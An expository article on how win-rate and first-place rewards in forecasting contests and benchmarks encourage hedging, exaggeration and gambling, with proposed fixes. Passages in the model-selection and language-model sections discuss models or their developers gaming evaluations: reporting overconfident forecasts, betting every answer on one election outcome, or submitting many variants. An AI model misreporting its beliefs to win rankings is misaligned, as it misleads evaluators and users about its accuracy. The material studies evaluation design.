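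The same conflict appears in real sales data from the M5 competition, where each series has up to 28 days available for testing. Corani and colleagues compared the Poisson distribution, which ties the variability of sales to their average level, with the negative binomial, which allows for larger spikes. On the CRPS, the negative binomial did better by both mean rank and mean scaled score. On the 97.5th percentile, the Poisson had the better mean rank when the test was short, but the negative binomial did when it was longer. On the 99.5th percentile, the Poisson had the better mean rank all the way to 28 days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at every test length.

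Two smaller collections, with 3,000 and 5,000 monthly series and at most 6 and 12 months for testing, showed the same pattern. On the two highest percentiles, the Poisson had the best mean rank at every test length, but the negative binomial's rank kept improving as the tests got longer. Nobody knows the true distribution in real data, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulation. The researchers consider the negative binomial the right choice because it wins on longer tests and because earlier studies of irregular demand also support it.

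This study is about model selection, not strategic behaviour. Both simulated models are fixed, so neither adjusts its forecasts to beat the other, and the study doesn't search for the forecast that would win most often. But a developer who compares checkpoints by win rate is doing model selection, and on short tests she would keep the overconfident one. A forecaster with the correct beliefs could also win more often on those tests by deliberately reporting the narrower distribution, because that report would have the same win rate as the overconfident model.

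A strategic forecaster would go further than 0.85. If each contest is a single point, the best reply to a rival who reports a 99th percentile of 2.33 is a number just below it, which wins about 99% of the time. The rival can then undercut that number, and so on until both report 0, the median, as their 99th percentile. Competition for wins makes models overconfident both here and on yes-or-no items, pushing high-percentile reports toward the middle and yes-or-no reports to the ends of the scale.

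### More items inside each task

Using 100,000 test sets in the simulation made the win rates more precise but did not correct the wrong ranking. With four points per set, the standard error of the true model's 9% win rate is about 0.1 percentage points. The confidence intervals on fev-bench have the same limitation. Shchur and colleagues compute them by resampling the 100 tasks, which shows whether a result depends on the choice of tasks, but not whether the tasks are too short for the better model to win.

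Putting more items inside each task does help, and for yes-or-no items there is a simple reason. Suppose a task has m items, a model gives the same report r on all of them, and the event happens on a share x. Its average Brier score on the task is

(r − x)² + x(1 − x)

The second term is the same for every model, so the report closest to x wins the task. With one item, x is either 0 or 1, so the highest report wins if x is 1 and the lowest wins if x is 0. With many independent items, x is usually near the true probability, so an honest report is hard to beat.

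The model that copies a calibrated market and exaggerates slightly is a good test of this. If the market's price is 0.8 on every item, an exact copy would tie every task, which is worth a win rate of 50%. The exaggerated reports do as follows:

| Independent items in each task | Win rate, reporting 0.81 | Win rate, reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 38% | 24% |
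| 100 | 46% | under 1% |

Once each task has five items, exaggerating no longer helps. The table omits the number of tasks because that number doesn't affect any of these figures.

Some distortion remains in short tasks. When the model has the same belief on every item and gives the same report throughout, the safest report is the median of x, because no rival that also gives a single report can beat it on more than half of the tasks. The median of x is also the best report when the evaluator takes the median of task scores, so it is always within 0.7/m of the belief.

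Even on a long task, honesty isn't the best reply to every rival. If a rival reports 0.9 on 100 items and the model believes 0.7, the honest report wins the task about 99% of the time. A report of 0.89 wins almost always, because it is closer than 0.9 to the share of items on which the event happens, unless the event happens on at least 90 of them. The model gains about one percentage point in its win rate by giving a much worse forecast. This incentive to misreport is weak, but a mean score would give the model a strong incentive to report honestly.

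The items also need to be reasonably independent, because a task whose items all resolve together gives only as much information as one item. High percentiles require more items, because a task has to include several of the rare outcomes that separate a good forecast from an overconfident one. A set of 28 points has only about a one-in-four chance of containing an outcome above its true 99th percentile. Corani and colleagues say it is difficult to determine exactly how long a task must be, since the answer depends on both the score and the unknown distribution of outcomes.

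The benchmark fev-bench, which they name as another user of win rates with the same weakness, is much less vulnerable because it awards wins by task, after averaging over all the series and test periods in each task. They describe its win rate as the share of *series* on which a model ranks first. One of its smaller tasks, weekly orders at the retailer Rohlik, has 280 values to forecast, and the daily M5 task has more than 850,000. Its probabilistic score also averages over nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, which leaves out the extreme percentiles where the simulation went most wrong. HELM Lite's tests had up to 1,000 questions each, which gave similar protection.

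The worrying cases are those where each contest is one question, as in the share of prediction markets that a model beats, or one short series. In these cases, an evaluator can still compare the model with its rival but average the score differences instead of counting wins. Unlike win counts, averages depend on the scale of each item's scores, so she has to choose scaling factors in advance if the items have different units. Brier scores already share the same units, so the main practical reason to count wins doesn't apply to them.

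## Rewarding first place on a leaderboard

A leaderboard that ranks forecasters by their total Brier or log scores over a whole test avoids the main problem with counting wins question by question, because a sum of proper scores is also proper. But if only first place is rewarded, a forecaster wants the best chance of having the top total, which isn't the same as the best expected total. The prize works like the weather forecaster's bonus for passing a threshold, except that the rivals' totals set the threshold.

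Contests of this kind are common. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) mentions the $1 million that Netflix offered to the team that best predicted film ratings, and Kaggle, a machine learning contest site where recruiters look for the people behind the top entries. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave the title of superforecaster to its top 2%. Organizers have good reason to offer one large prize, which attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. A benchmark becomes the same kind of contest if its users adopt the top model and ignore the rest.

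### Two forecasters and one event

When a leaderboard has only one question, whoever wins that question takes first place, so the incentive to exaggerate is the same as when an evaluator counts wins. But most forecasters also care about their score for its own sake. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who are each paid according to a proper score and get a bonus, in money or satisfaction, for beating the other. They found that a forecaster who wants to win should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than her belief. They worked out her best report against an honest rival and what happens when the rival also wants to win.

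A simplified version shows how the two motives trade off. Suppose a forecaster loses her Brier score and gains a bonus b if she wins, and that her rival knows nothing useful and is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 1. Her best report is then

p + b(p − ½)

up to a limit of 0 or 1. With a belief of 0.7, she should report 0.8 if the bonus is 0.5 and 1 if it is 1.5 or more.

Anyone who relies on such forecasts will think the forecasters are overconfident, even if their beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it. In the simplified version, if she knows b, she can solve the formula backwards to recover the belief behind a report of 0.8. But she can't recover the belief behind a report of 1, because every belief above some level leads to that report.

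### Ahead and behind

On a longer test, the best strategy depends on how the forecaster stands against her rivals. Take two forecasters, and define the lead as the rival's total Brier score minus hers, so that a positive lead is good for her. Write L for the lead she expects at the end and σ for its standard deviation. If many independent questions contribute to the lead, it roughly follows a bell curve, and

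chance of winning ≈ Φ(L/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If she expects to finish ahead, L is positive and a smaller σ improves her chances. If she expects to finish behind, L is negative and a larger σ improves them. A sports team does the same when it slows the game down to protect a lead or attempts long shots because it is losing.

She can change σ while giving up little of her expected lead. A misreport of size e lowers her expected lead by only e², but it changes the variance of the lead roughly in proportion to e. So unless L is zero, some small misreport raises her chance of winning.

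What increases the variance is distance from the rival's report. If she reports r on a question and the rival reports q, the question adds 4p(1 − p)(r − q)² to the variance of the lead, a formula that MacKay also uses to compare forecasters. If they give the same report, the question can't change the lead at all. Maximizing the chance of winning over her report on one question, with the others held fixed, gives approximately

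r = (p + cq)/(1 + c), where c = 2p(1 − p)L/σ²

When a forecaster is ahead, c is positive and her best report is a weighted average of her belief and the rival's report. When she is behind, c is negative and her best report exaggerates the difference between her belief and the rival's report. If c is near or below −1, her best report is 0 or 1. The formula assumes that she can predict the rival's report and learns nothing about the event from it.

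The effect can be large near the end of a contest. Suppose 20 independent questions remain, and on each one a forecaster believes 0.7 and her only rival reports 0.6. Counting a tie as half a win, her chances are:

| Position with 20 questions left | Report on each question | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Behind by 1 point | 0.70 (honest) | 2% |
| Behind by 1 point | 0.82 | 11% |
| Ahead by 0.2 points | 0.70 (honest) | 83% |
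| Ahead by 0.2 points | 0.60 (copying the rival) | 100% |

A forecaster who is 1 point behind after 80 questions has an average Brier score only 0.0125 worse than her rival's. If the leader copies the rival, the leader can no longer lose, but copying worsens the leader's expected Brier score by 0.01 per question.

MacKay did almost exactly this in a football forecasting contest run by the mathematics department at the University of York. In 2010, MacKay was leading with a few World Cup games to go. To protect the lead, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones MacKay had calculated, and noticed that they nearly matched the bookmakers' odds. The head of department, who was in second place, had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score. After the contest switched to the log score, some players who were behind put all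 their probability on one outcome in the last matches and finished with a score of minus infinity.

MacKay concludes that everyone should submit all their forecasts in advance. This would have prevented the late manoeuvres at York, because nobody would have known the standings. But a contestant who knows beforehand that she is much better or worse than the others has the same incentive from the start.

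### The belief that honesty wins in the long run

Aldous (2019) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that a player whose only objective is to win should not report truthfully. Many people assume that this problem disappears on a long enough test, because skill eventually outweighs luck. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call the idea folklore and trace one statement of it to Aldous's paper. Earlier in that paper, Aldous does write that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'", but the sentence follows a remark about the expected score.

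Monroe and colleagues disprove the folklore with a simple contest in which forecasters predict tosses of biased coins. One forecaster knows each coin's bias, while her rivals know only that it is equally likely to favor either side. If everyone is honest, she reports a probability of 0.9 for the likelier side of every coin and her rivals report 0.5.

The rivals then have an average Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If the likelier side comes up on a share x of the tosses, a forecaster who reports r for that side every time has an average score of r² + x(1 − 2r). An honest report of 0.9 scores better than 0.25 when x is above 0.7. A hedged report of 0.7, halfway between her belief and her rivals' reports, does so when x is above 0.6. By hedging, she wins every contest she would have won honestly, as well as those where x is between 0.6 and 0.7, even though her expected Brier score worsens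 from 0.09 to 0.13.

Their theorem also holds when everyone deviates a little from honesty. With a belief of 0.9 and at least 32 events, moving every report by 0.2 is strictly better than any strategy whose root-mean-square deviation from her beliefs is within 0.04, as long as her rivals are equally close to honest. A contest with 32 or more events therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is that close to honest.

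If the rivals report exactly 0.5, a report closer to 0.5 than the halfway report is more likely to win. A report of 0.51 wins whenever x is above 0.505. But the halfway report is safe if the rivals' reports differ slightly from 0.5.

How much she gains is another matter, and the theorem doesn't give a figure. With rivals at exactly 0.5, her chances of failing to win are:

| Events | Honest report of 0.9 | Hedged report of 0.7 |
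|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 32 | 0.08% | 0.0006% |
| 64 | 0.0002% | under one in a billion |

The misreport stays at 0.2 per question however many events the contest has, but it raises her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point at 32 events and by about two in a million at 64. A person would hardly bother to misreport for so small a gain. A developer who compared two versions of a model by how often each won such contests would need, on average, over a thousand contests of 32 events to see the honest version win one fewer than the misreporting version.

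The formula for c shows why the misreport doesn't shrink as questions are added. When one forecaster is better than another by a fixed amount per question, L and σ² both grow in proportion to the number of questions, so their ratio and the best report stay the same. But L/σ, which determines the chance of winning, grows as the square root of the number of questions, so the leader becomes nearly certain to win whether she hedges or not.

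The result also depends on the rivals being nearly honest, and they have no reason to be. Monroe and colleagues could work out the full equilibrium only for very short contests. With one event and one rival, the informed forecaster reports certainty and the rival chooses between 0 and 1 at random. If her belief is 0.9, she wins 70% of the time, whereas an honest report would win only 50% against the same rival. With two events and a belief of 0.6 on each, she reports 0.5 on both 37.5% of the time and otherwise reports certainty on one and 0.5 on the other, so she never reports her actual belief. For more than two events, nobody knows whether there is an equilibrium in which the leader hedges and the others exaggerate.

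### When two close rivals are nearly honest

The same paper also proves that two contestants will both report nearly what they believe if neither can be confident of winning and each is uncertain enough about the difference between their final scores.

The argument relies on the rule that an affine transformation of a proper score stays proper. A contestant's chance of winning, as a function of her score on one question, follows a cumulative bell curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If the contest is close, she is near the middle, and if the total is uncertain enough, one question moves her only a short distance along the curve. The curve is almost straight over that distance, so maximizing her chance of winning is almost the same as maximizing her score.

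Monroe and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The standard deviation of the difference in total scores must be more than 4 points whatever she reports, and her chance of winning must stay roughly between 20% and 80%. The largest misreport on any question then shrinks at least as fast as the inverse fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the guaranteed limit takes 16 times as many questions. MacKay's variance formula implies that meeting the first condition takes at least 400 questions if two contestants' reports typically differ by 0.2.

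But a long test makes the other condition harder to meet. If one contestant is slightly better, adding questions separates their totals until the weaker one has no realistic chance of winning. The result therefore suits contests of moderate length or contestants who are very evenly matched, and it covers only two people.

### A crowd of good rivals

A contestant who is only as skilled as her rivals still has reason to exaggerate if there are many of them, because she has to beat the best score among them. If 20 equally skilled rivals have independent scores, the best of the 20 will on average be almost two standard deviations above the group's mean, so she should expect to finish behind it. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this is usual in real competitions, with a group of good forecasters exaggerating to stand out from one another. They also conjecture that one of the best forecasters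 will still usually win if there are enough events.

In this case the distortion does fade on a longer test. If the rivals are equally skilled and the questions are independent, her expected deficit grows only as the square root of the number of questions, while σ² grows in proportion to it. The ratio of the deficit to σ² therefore shrinks slowly, and so does the best misreport.

Aldous's simulations illustrate how much luck matters in a large contest. In them, 300 contestants forecast 100 questions, and their typical errors in estimating the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. When two people competed, someone whose errors were 0.05 smaller than her opponent's won about 75% of the time. When all 300 competed, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won.

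The best forecasters all gave nearly the same, nearly correct probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Forecasters with errors of around 0.1 did worse on average, but there were many of them and their errors went in different directions, so some were bound to have errors that mostly pointed toward what happened. No contestant in the simulation was strategic, but one who wanted to win could imitate these lucky forecasters by adding random errors to her reports.

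The result depends on including almost perfect contestants. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.1 and 0.4, better forecasters won more often, though less often than one might expect. Aldous also points out that real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the simulated errors were independent.

### Staking every answer on one election

So far the questions have been independent. If many answers depend on one uncertain event, a forecaster can bet on the same outcome of that event throughout the test, and this gamble becomes more reliable as the test gets longer.

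*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a system that has to predict American politics in 2025 from the vantage point of September 2024. One question might be whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Suppose the right probability is 0.9 if the Republicans win the presidential election and 0.2 if the Democrats do, and that each party has an even chance. The honest report is 0.55. But the system has a better chance of finishing first if it picks a winner of the election and answers every question as if that result were certain. If it picks correctly, it does very well on all the questions at once.

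The paper reduces this to a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if tails, a one-third chance. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin reports one half on everything and has a log score of −0.69 per question. A gambler who reports two thirds on everything scores about −0.64 if the coin lands heads and −0.87 if it lands tails. The average is about −0.75, so the gamble lowers the expected score. But on a long test, the honest forecaster almost never comes first if some others bet on heads and some on tails.

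Suppose a new entrant faces 20 equally good rivals who all honestly report one half. If she does the same, all 21 tie and she wins one time in 21, or about 5% of the time. If she bets on heads instead, she beats all 20 when more than about 58.5% of the questions resolve yes. With 100 questions, this happens about 96% of the time if the coin lands heads and practically never if it lands tails. She therefore wins about 48% of the time overall, about ten times as often as by being honest.

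With 20 questions the gamble would win only 41% of the time, and with 1,000 it would win almost exactly half the time. Adding questions averages out the luck in individual answers, but not the luck of the hidden coin. The number of rivals matters more. Against one honest rival, the gamble's 48% is slightly worse than the 50% she would get by answering honestly and tying, but against two she would win only a third of the time by being honest.

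Honesty becomes a very poor strategy if the other contestants gamble too. When some bet on heads and others on tails, a lone honest forecaster wins a 100-question contest only if neither bet pays off, which happens about 4% of the time. The gamblers' confident reports also contain no information about which way the coin will land.

The paper recommends testing forecasters on several separate periods. The evaluator has to change both the date from which the system forecasts and the dates of the questions, so that the 2024 election is uncertain in only one of the periods. A system that gambles in every period is then unlikely to do well in all of them, which helps expose persistent gambling. But if the evaluator still adds up the scores and rewards only the top total, a contestant can gamble in one period and be honest in the rest. She still wins about half the time against rivals who would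 otherwise tie with her.

### What basketball forecasters did

Kaggle's annual contest on the American college basketball tournament provides the clearest evidence that people respond to these incentives. Entrants give a win probability for every possible pairing of teams, and Kaggle ranks entrants by their average log score on the 63 games played. In the early contests, each entrant could submit two sets of probabilities, and only the better-scoring set counted.

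*Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014), by the winners of the 2014 contest, examines how much of their success was luck. They simulated the tournament 10,000 times with all 433 entries, assuming that one of their own two entries gave the exact probability of every game. That entry won only 16% of the simulated contests. When they assumed instead that their other entry was exact, it won 12%. An entry with the exact probabilities was at least 50 times as likely to win as one drawn at random, but it still finished outside the top ten more than half the time. More than 330 entries won at least one simulated contest.

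Some entrants concluded that they should take more risks. In their slides for a talk, *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, Arfa and Femiano (2015) advised others to "gamble more" by adjusting the predictions for a few games by hand. They wrote that most of the top teams had done this, and so had most of the bottom teams. One would expect both results from a strategy that increases variance. Arfa and Femiano had finished 79th out of 341.

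Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, made the strategy systematic. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article from his employer, he beat more than 440 competitors by forecasting their entries as well as the games. He built one statistical model of the results and another of his rivals' likely entries, based on those from 2015. He then simulated 10,000 leaderboards and looked for the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five, which was enough for a prize. He estimated that his honest probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a prize and that his two optimized entries raised this to 25%.

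These figures come from his own model, and some of the gain may come from having a second, different entry rather than from distorting the first. One win also proves little in a contest with so much luck. The next year, when only the top three won prizes, he put his chance of winning one at about 4%. But his account shows that a skilled contestant deliberately optimized for rank and submitted something other than his best estimates.

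*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who described a similar approach. The winner chose answers to maximize the probability of winning, estimated as the chance that a set of predictions was accurate divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. By this estimate, a plausible forecast that nobody else had made gave a better chance of winning than a slightly more plausible one that many people shared.

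### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Permanent forecasting platforms have a milder version of the same problem, because they offer titles and prizes to their best users. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a short tournament with five questions about quantities, 30 ordinary players and one player who knew the true distribution behind every answer. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly, 16.2% by distorting one report in the best way they found, and 17.3% by distorting two. They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting, so the gain over honesty is clear, but the difference between distorting one and two reports could be chance. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single report gained much less.

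They also simulated a contest of ten yes-or-no questions among 35 players. Five were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. These players were the most likely to reach the top five, followed by unskilled players and then skilled players who exaggerated every forecast slightly. Honest skilled players were the least likely. The contest rewarded noise more than accuracy, though ten questions is far fewer than most benchmarks have.

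On some platforms, the score itself was also flawed. Good Judgment Open, which recruits superforecasters from its top 2%, averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the first few days made up the whole score; otherwise, those days were a small part of a long average. The weight on an early report therefore depended on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. An early report has a weight of 1 if the event happens and 2/52 if it doesn't, so reporting 74% early gives the best expected score.

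Sempere and Lawsen saw such a pattern in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early probabilities were too high. They don't think the forecasters did this consciously. Users who happen to report high early probabilities rise in the rankings, and others learn from their own scores. Good Judgment told the researchers that it had reported the flaw to the American intelligence agency that sponsored the original tournament, but the other participants had voted against fixing it. Its superforecasters use a platform with a proper score.

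Competition for rank also discourages people from sharing what they know. One of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because comments help rivals. Most of the top ten commented on fewer than one in six of the questions they forecast.

### Language models and their many variants

There is much less evidence about language models. None of these studies trained a model to finish first or looked for signs that one had learned to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* raises the possibility that models bet on one version of the future, but says it is unclear whether current ones do. In 2025, models often gave contradictory answers to related questions, and a model can't bet a whole test on an election result unless its answers all assume the same result.

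A leaderboard can select for such bets even when they aren't deliberate. If many models have different biases, some will favor one election result across all their forecasts and others will favor the opposite result. After the election, the top-ranked models will probably be ones that favored the actual result. The paper calls this a winner's curse, because the top model's score overstates how well it will forecast next time.

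A developer can make a winning gamble much more likely by submitting several variants of a model. In the contest with the hidden coin, 100 questions and 20 honest rivals, one gambling entry wins 48% of the time. If the developer enters one variant that bets on heads and another that bets on tails, one of them wins about 96% of the time. The developer can then publicize the variant that won and leave out the other. Kaggle's rule that only the better of two entries counts had the same effect.

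Submitting more variants raises the chance of first place even if they aren't designed to disagree. Aldous gives an example with 100 independent questions whose true probabilities are all 0.5. A perfect forecaster has a total Brier score of exactly 25. A forecaster who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected total of 26, but beats the perfect one about 15% of the time. If a developer submits ten such variants with independent errors, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 80%. With 20 variants, it is about 95%.

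Different training runs, prompts or checkpoints could supply that variation by accident. Real variants of a model share most of their errors, so ten of them are equivalent to fewer than ten independent attempts. The developer learns little from the winner's score. With 20 independent variants, the best total would average about 24, which looks better than perfect forecasting, but that variant's expected score on 100 new questions would be 26.

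## Picking a winner without rewarding distorted reports

A prize for the highest total score leads contestants to gamble or hedge, so an organizer who wants a single winner has to pick one another way. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the method must involve chance if honest reporting is to be strictly the best strategy. Without chance, a contest has only finitely many possible results, but an entrant can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must do equally well. They propose a lottery in which better scores give entrants better odds of winning.

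### A lottery weighted by scores

Take a single question with n entrants. Once the outcome is known, the organizer computes everyone's Brier score and gives each entrant this chance of the prize:

chance = (1/n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

Each entrant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if her score is better than her rivals' average and falls if it is worse. The chances add up to 1, and none is negative because Brier scores lie between 0 and 1.

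Suppose Ann believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports it, while Ben reports 0.9 and Cara reports 0.4. Their chances are:

| Entrant | Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 40.5% | 17.2% |
| Cara | 0.4 | 23.0% | 49.7% |

If Ann reports honestly, she believes she has a 35.5% chance of winning. If she reports 1 instead, her chance is 39.5% if the event happens and 16.2% if it doesn't, which averages 32.5% when weighted by her belief. In an ordinary contest, she would have no chance with an honest report, because Ben beats her if the event happens and Cara beats her if it doesn't, but she would win 70% of the time with a report of 1.

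The lottery works because Ann's report affects her chance of winning only through her own Brier score, which is multiplied by a fixed number. Her rivals' scores depend on the outcome but not on her report, so the proof for plain averages applies, even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does. A contest that multiplied her score by a rival's report would lack this protection. If she thought the rival always knew the answer, she would expect to earn something only when the event happened, so she should always report 1.

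Witkowski and colleagues show that entrants can gain by misreporting if each one's chance of winning is her share of the total points, where her points are one minus her Brier score. If two entrants both believe the probability is 0.9 and one of them reports 0.8 instead, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.9%. The total depends on the outcome, so dividing by it distorts the incentive just as dividing by a baseline's score does.

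The lottery rewards honesty, but it often picks the wrong person. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, even if she is certain and right and everyone else is certain and wrong. With 100 entrants, that is 2%. The incentive to be honest is also weak, because misreporting by e lowers an entrant's chance by only e²/n. A misreport of 0.1 among 100 entrants lowers it by one in ten thousand. For two entrants and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other method that makes honesty strictly the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often. They also show that no such method can be built on the log score, because that score has no worst value.

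### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists had already used lotteries to deal with risk aversion. A risk-averse forecaster who is paid cash according to her score shades her reports toward one half. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a payment that removes this incentive. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins a fixed prize if her Brier score is below it. Her chance of winning is therefore one minus her Brier score. Because she either wins the prize or gets nothing, she does best to maximize that chance, whatever her attitude to risk. A contest lottery has the same advantage because it also has only one prize.

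A 2010 version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, reports an experiment in which 153 students in Japan predicted the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The students knew how many balls of each colour the urn held, which determined the correct probabilities. Their reports were closer to those probabilities when they played for the fixed prize than when their payment depended directly on the Brier score.

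A later and less encouraging study, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), found that telling people about the incentives made their reports less truthful and biased them toward the centre. The 2020 version, *Belief Elicitation*, reported an error rate above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers. An organizer who uses a lottery may therefore get more truthful reports by telling human entrants only that honesty is their best policy, without showing them the formula.

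### From one question to many

One way to extend the lottery to a longer contest is to pick one question at random and hold the lottery on that question alone. An entrant then has the best chance of winning if she reports honestly, however the questions are related, because her overall chance is the average of her chances on the separate questions. But extra questions don't help the best forecaster much. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with fair coins, in which one entrant always correctly reports 0.5 and her rival always reports 1. The better forecaster wins 62.5% of the time, whether there are ten coins or ten thousand.

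The other way is to hold a separate lottery on every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the example with fair coins, the better forecaster has a 62.5% chance of winning each lottery, so she wins the prize about 88% of the time with 20 coins and over 99% of the time with 100. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. The organizer can announce outcomes along the way, as long as she doesn't draw any lottery until all the reports are in.

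When each question has its own lottery, honesty depends on a condition that Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. Each entrant must believe that neither the outcome of one question nor her rivals' reports on it gives any information about the other questions. Under this condition, an honest report maximizes her chance of winning that question's lottery and minimizes each rival's chance, without affecting the other lotteries.

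Exaggerating can raise an entrant's chance of winning when the questions' outcomes are correlated. Suppose a contest holds a lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Two entrants face many questions that all resolve the same way, and both believe there is an 80% chance that the events will happen. If both report honestly, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 100% throughout and the events happen, she wins each lottery with probability 52%, which over enough questions makes her almost certain to win the prize. Her overall chance therefore rises to nearly 80%. If the prize depended on a lottery on one random question, the same exaggeration would lower her chance to 48%. Witkowski and colleagues leave open how much harm mild correlation does.

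Separate lotteries also need many questions when the entrants are close in skill. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 on every question, and one entrant reports 0.7 while the other reports 0.6. If the highest total wins, the better forecaster needs about 230 independent questions for a 95% chance of winning. With a lottery on each question, she has only a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery, and she needs about 27,000 questions.

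The problem gets worse as the number of entrants grows. If one of 100 entrants is certain and right every time, and the other 99 are certain and wrong, the perfect forecaster will win an average of two lotteries over 100 questions. Each of the others will win about one on average, but at least one of the 99 will usually win four or more.

### Adding noise to the final ranking

A different approach is to keep the total scores and make the choice of the winner slightly random. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, use a standard machine learning method called multiplicative weights. If Bᵢ is entrant i's total Brier score, her chance of winning is

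exp(−ηBᵢ) / (exp(−ηB₁) + … + exp(−ηBₙ))

The organizer chooses the positive number η. A lead of one point multiplies an entrant's odds against a given rival by e^η, so the top scorer nearly always wins when η is large, and the choice is almost random when η is small. The organizer could get similar results by adding a random number to each total and picking the highest.

When η is small, no single question can change an entrant's chance of winning by much, so reports stay close to honest. Two close rivals report almost honestly for the same reason when their final scores are uncertain enough, but here the organizer supplies the uncertainty.

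Frongillo and colleagues call a method approximately honest within γ if, for any report more than γ away from an entrant's belief, some other report gives her a better chance of winning whatever her rivals do. This is much harder to satisfy than a requirement that misreporting gain little, which an organizer could meet by choosing the winner almost at random. They prove that their method is approximately honest within 4η when η is below one quarter, assuming that questions are independent and that entrants wouldn't change their beliefs on seeing their rivals' reports.

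The table compares the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of success. The two-entrant column uses the earlier forecasters who report 0.7 and 0.6. The last column comes from the theorems about 100 entrants, where success means picking someone whose average squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Method | Honesty guarantee | Questions for two entrants | Questions for 100 entrants |
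|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins | None | 230 | 1,500 |
| A lottery on each question | Exact, if questions are independent | 27,000 | 444,000 |
| Noisy selection | Within 0.04 (two entrants) or 0.01 (100 entrants) | 29,000 | 166,000 |

The first row assumes that everyone is honest anyway. The figures for 100 entrants are upper limits, so a smaller number might be enough. They are still high for detecting a gap of 0.1 in average squared error, which is large, equivalent to missing the true probability by about 0.32 on every question. For comparison, Kaggle's basketball contest has hundreds of entrants and scores 63 games.

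Frongillo and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, noisy selection with strategic entrants needs a number of questions of the same order as the best possible method with honest entrants. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants for both noisy selection and the highest total, and slightly faster than the number of entrants for separate lotteries. But the constants also matter to an organizer, and the upper limit for noisy selection is about a hundred times that for an ordinary contest.

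In practice the organizer might be able to use much less noise than the guarantee requires. With the same two forecasters and η = 0.2, the guarantee is nearly useless because it allows misreports of up to 0.8. But the better forecaster's best misreport is less than 0.01, since the two reports are close and one question changes the lead only slightly. At this setting, about 1,600 questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of winning. An organizer who knows roughly how much the entrants disagree can make this kind of calculation, though she gives up a guarantee that covers every possible rival.

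Entrants can still gain slightly by misreporting under an approximately honest method, so they may spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their forecasts. A smaller η reduces this gain but requires a longer contest. Nobody knows whether an exactly honest method can be as efficient as noisy selection.

### Scoring entrants against their best peers

In *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to remove luck without adding randomness. They attribute the incentive to gamble to noise in the outcomes. For example, if an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who reported 0.06 gets a poor Brier score of 0.88, although her forecast was excellent.

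This noise can help a forecaster who exaggerates her report. Suppose 19 of 20 forecasters put the probability of heads on a fair coin toss close to 0.5, and the other reports 0.6. If the coin lands heads, she wins because her report is closest to the outcome of 1. If the organizer could instead score reports by their distance from the true probability, she would come last. The organizer doesn't have the true probability but can estimate it from the other entrants' forecasts.

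To score an entrant on a question, WOMAC first sets aside her own reports and the outcome of that question. It finds the peers with the best Brier scores on the other questions, typically the top 5%, and averages their reports on this question. Her penalty is the squared difference between her report and that average. In the example, if the best peers average 0.04, her penalty for reporting 0.06 is 0.0004. The organizer adds up each entrant's penalties over all the questions, and the entrant with the lowest total wins. The same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner.

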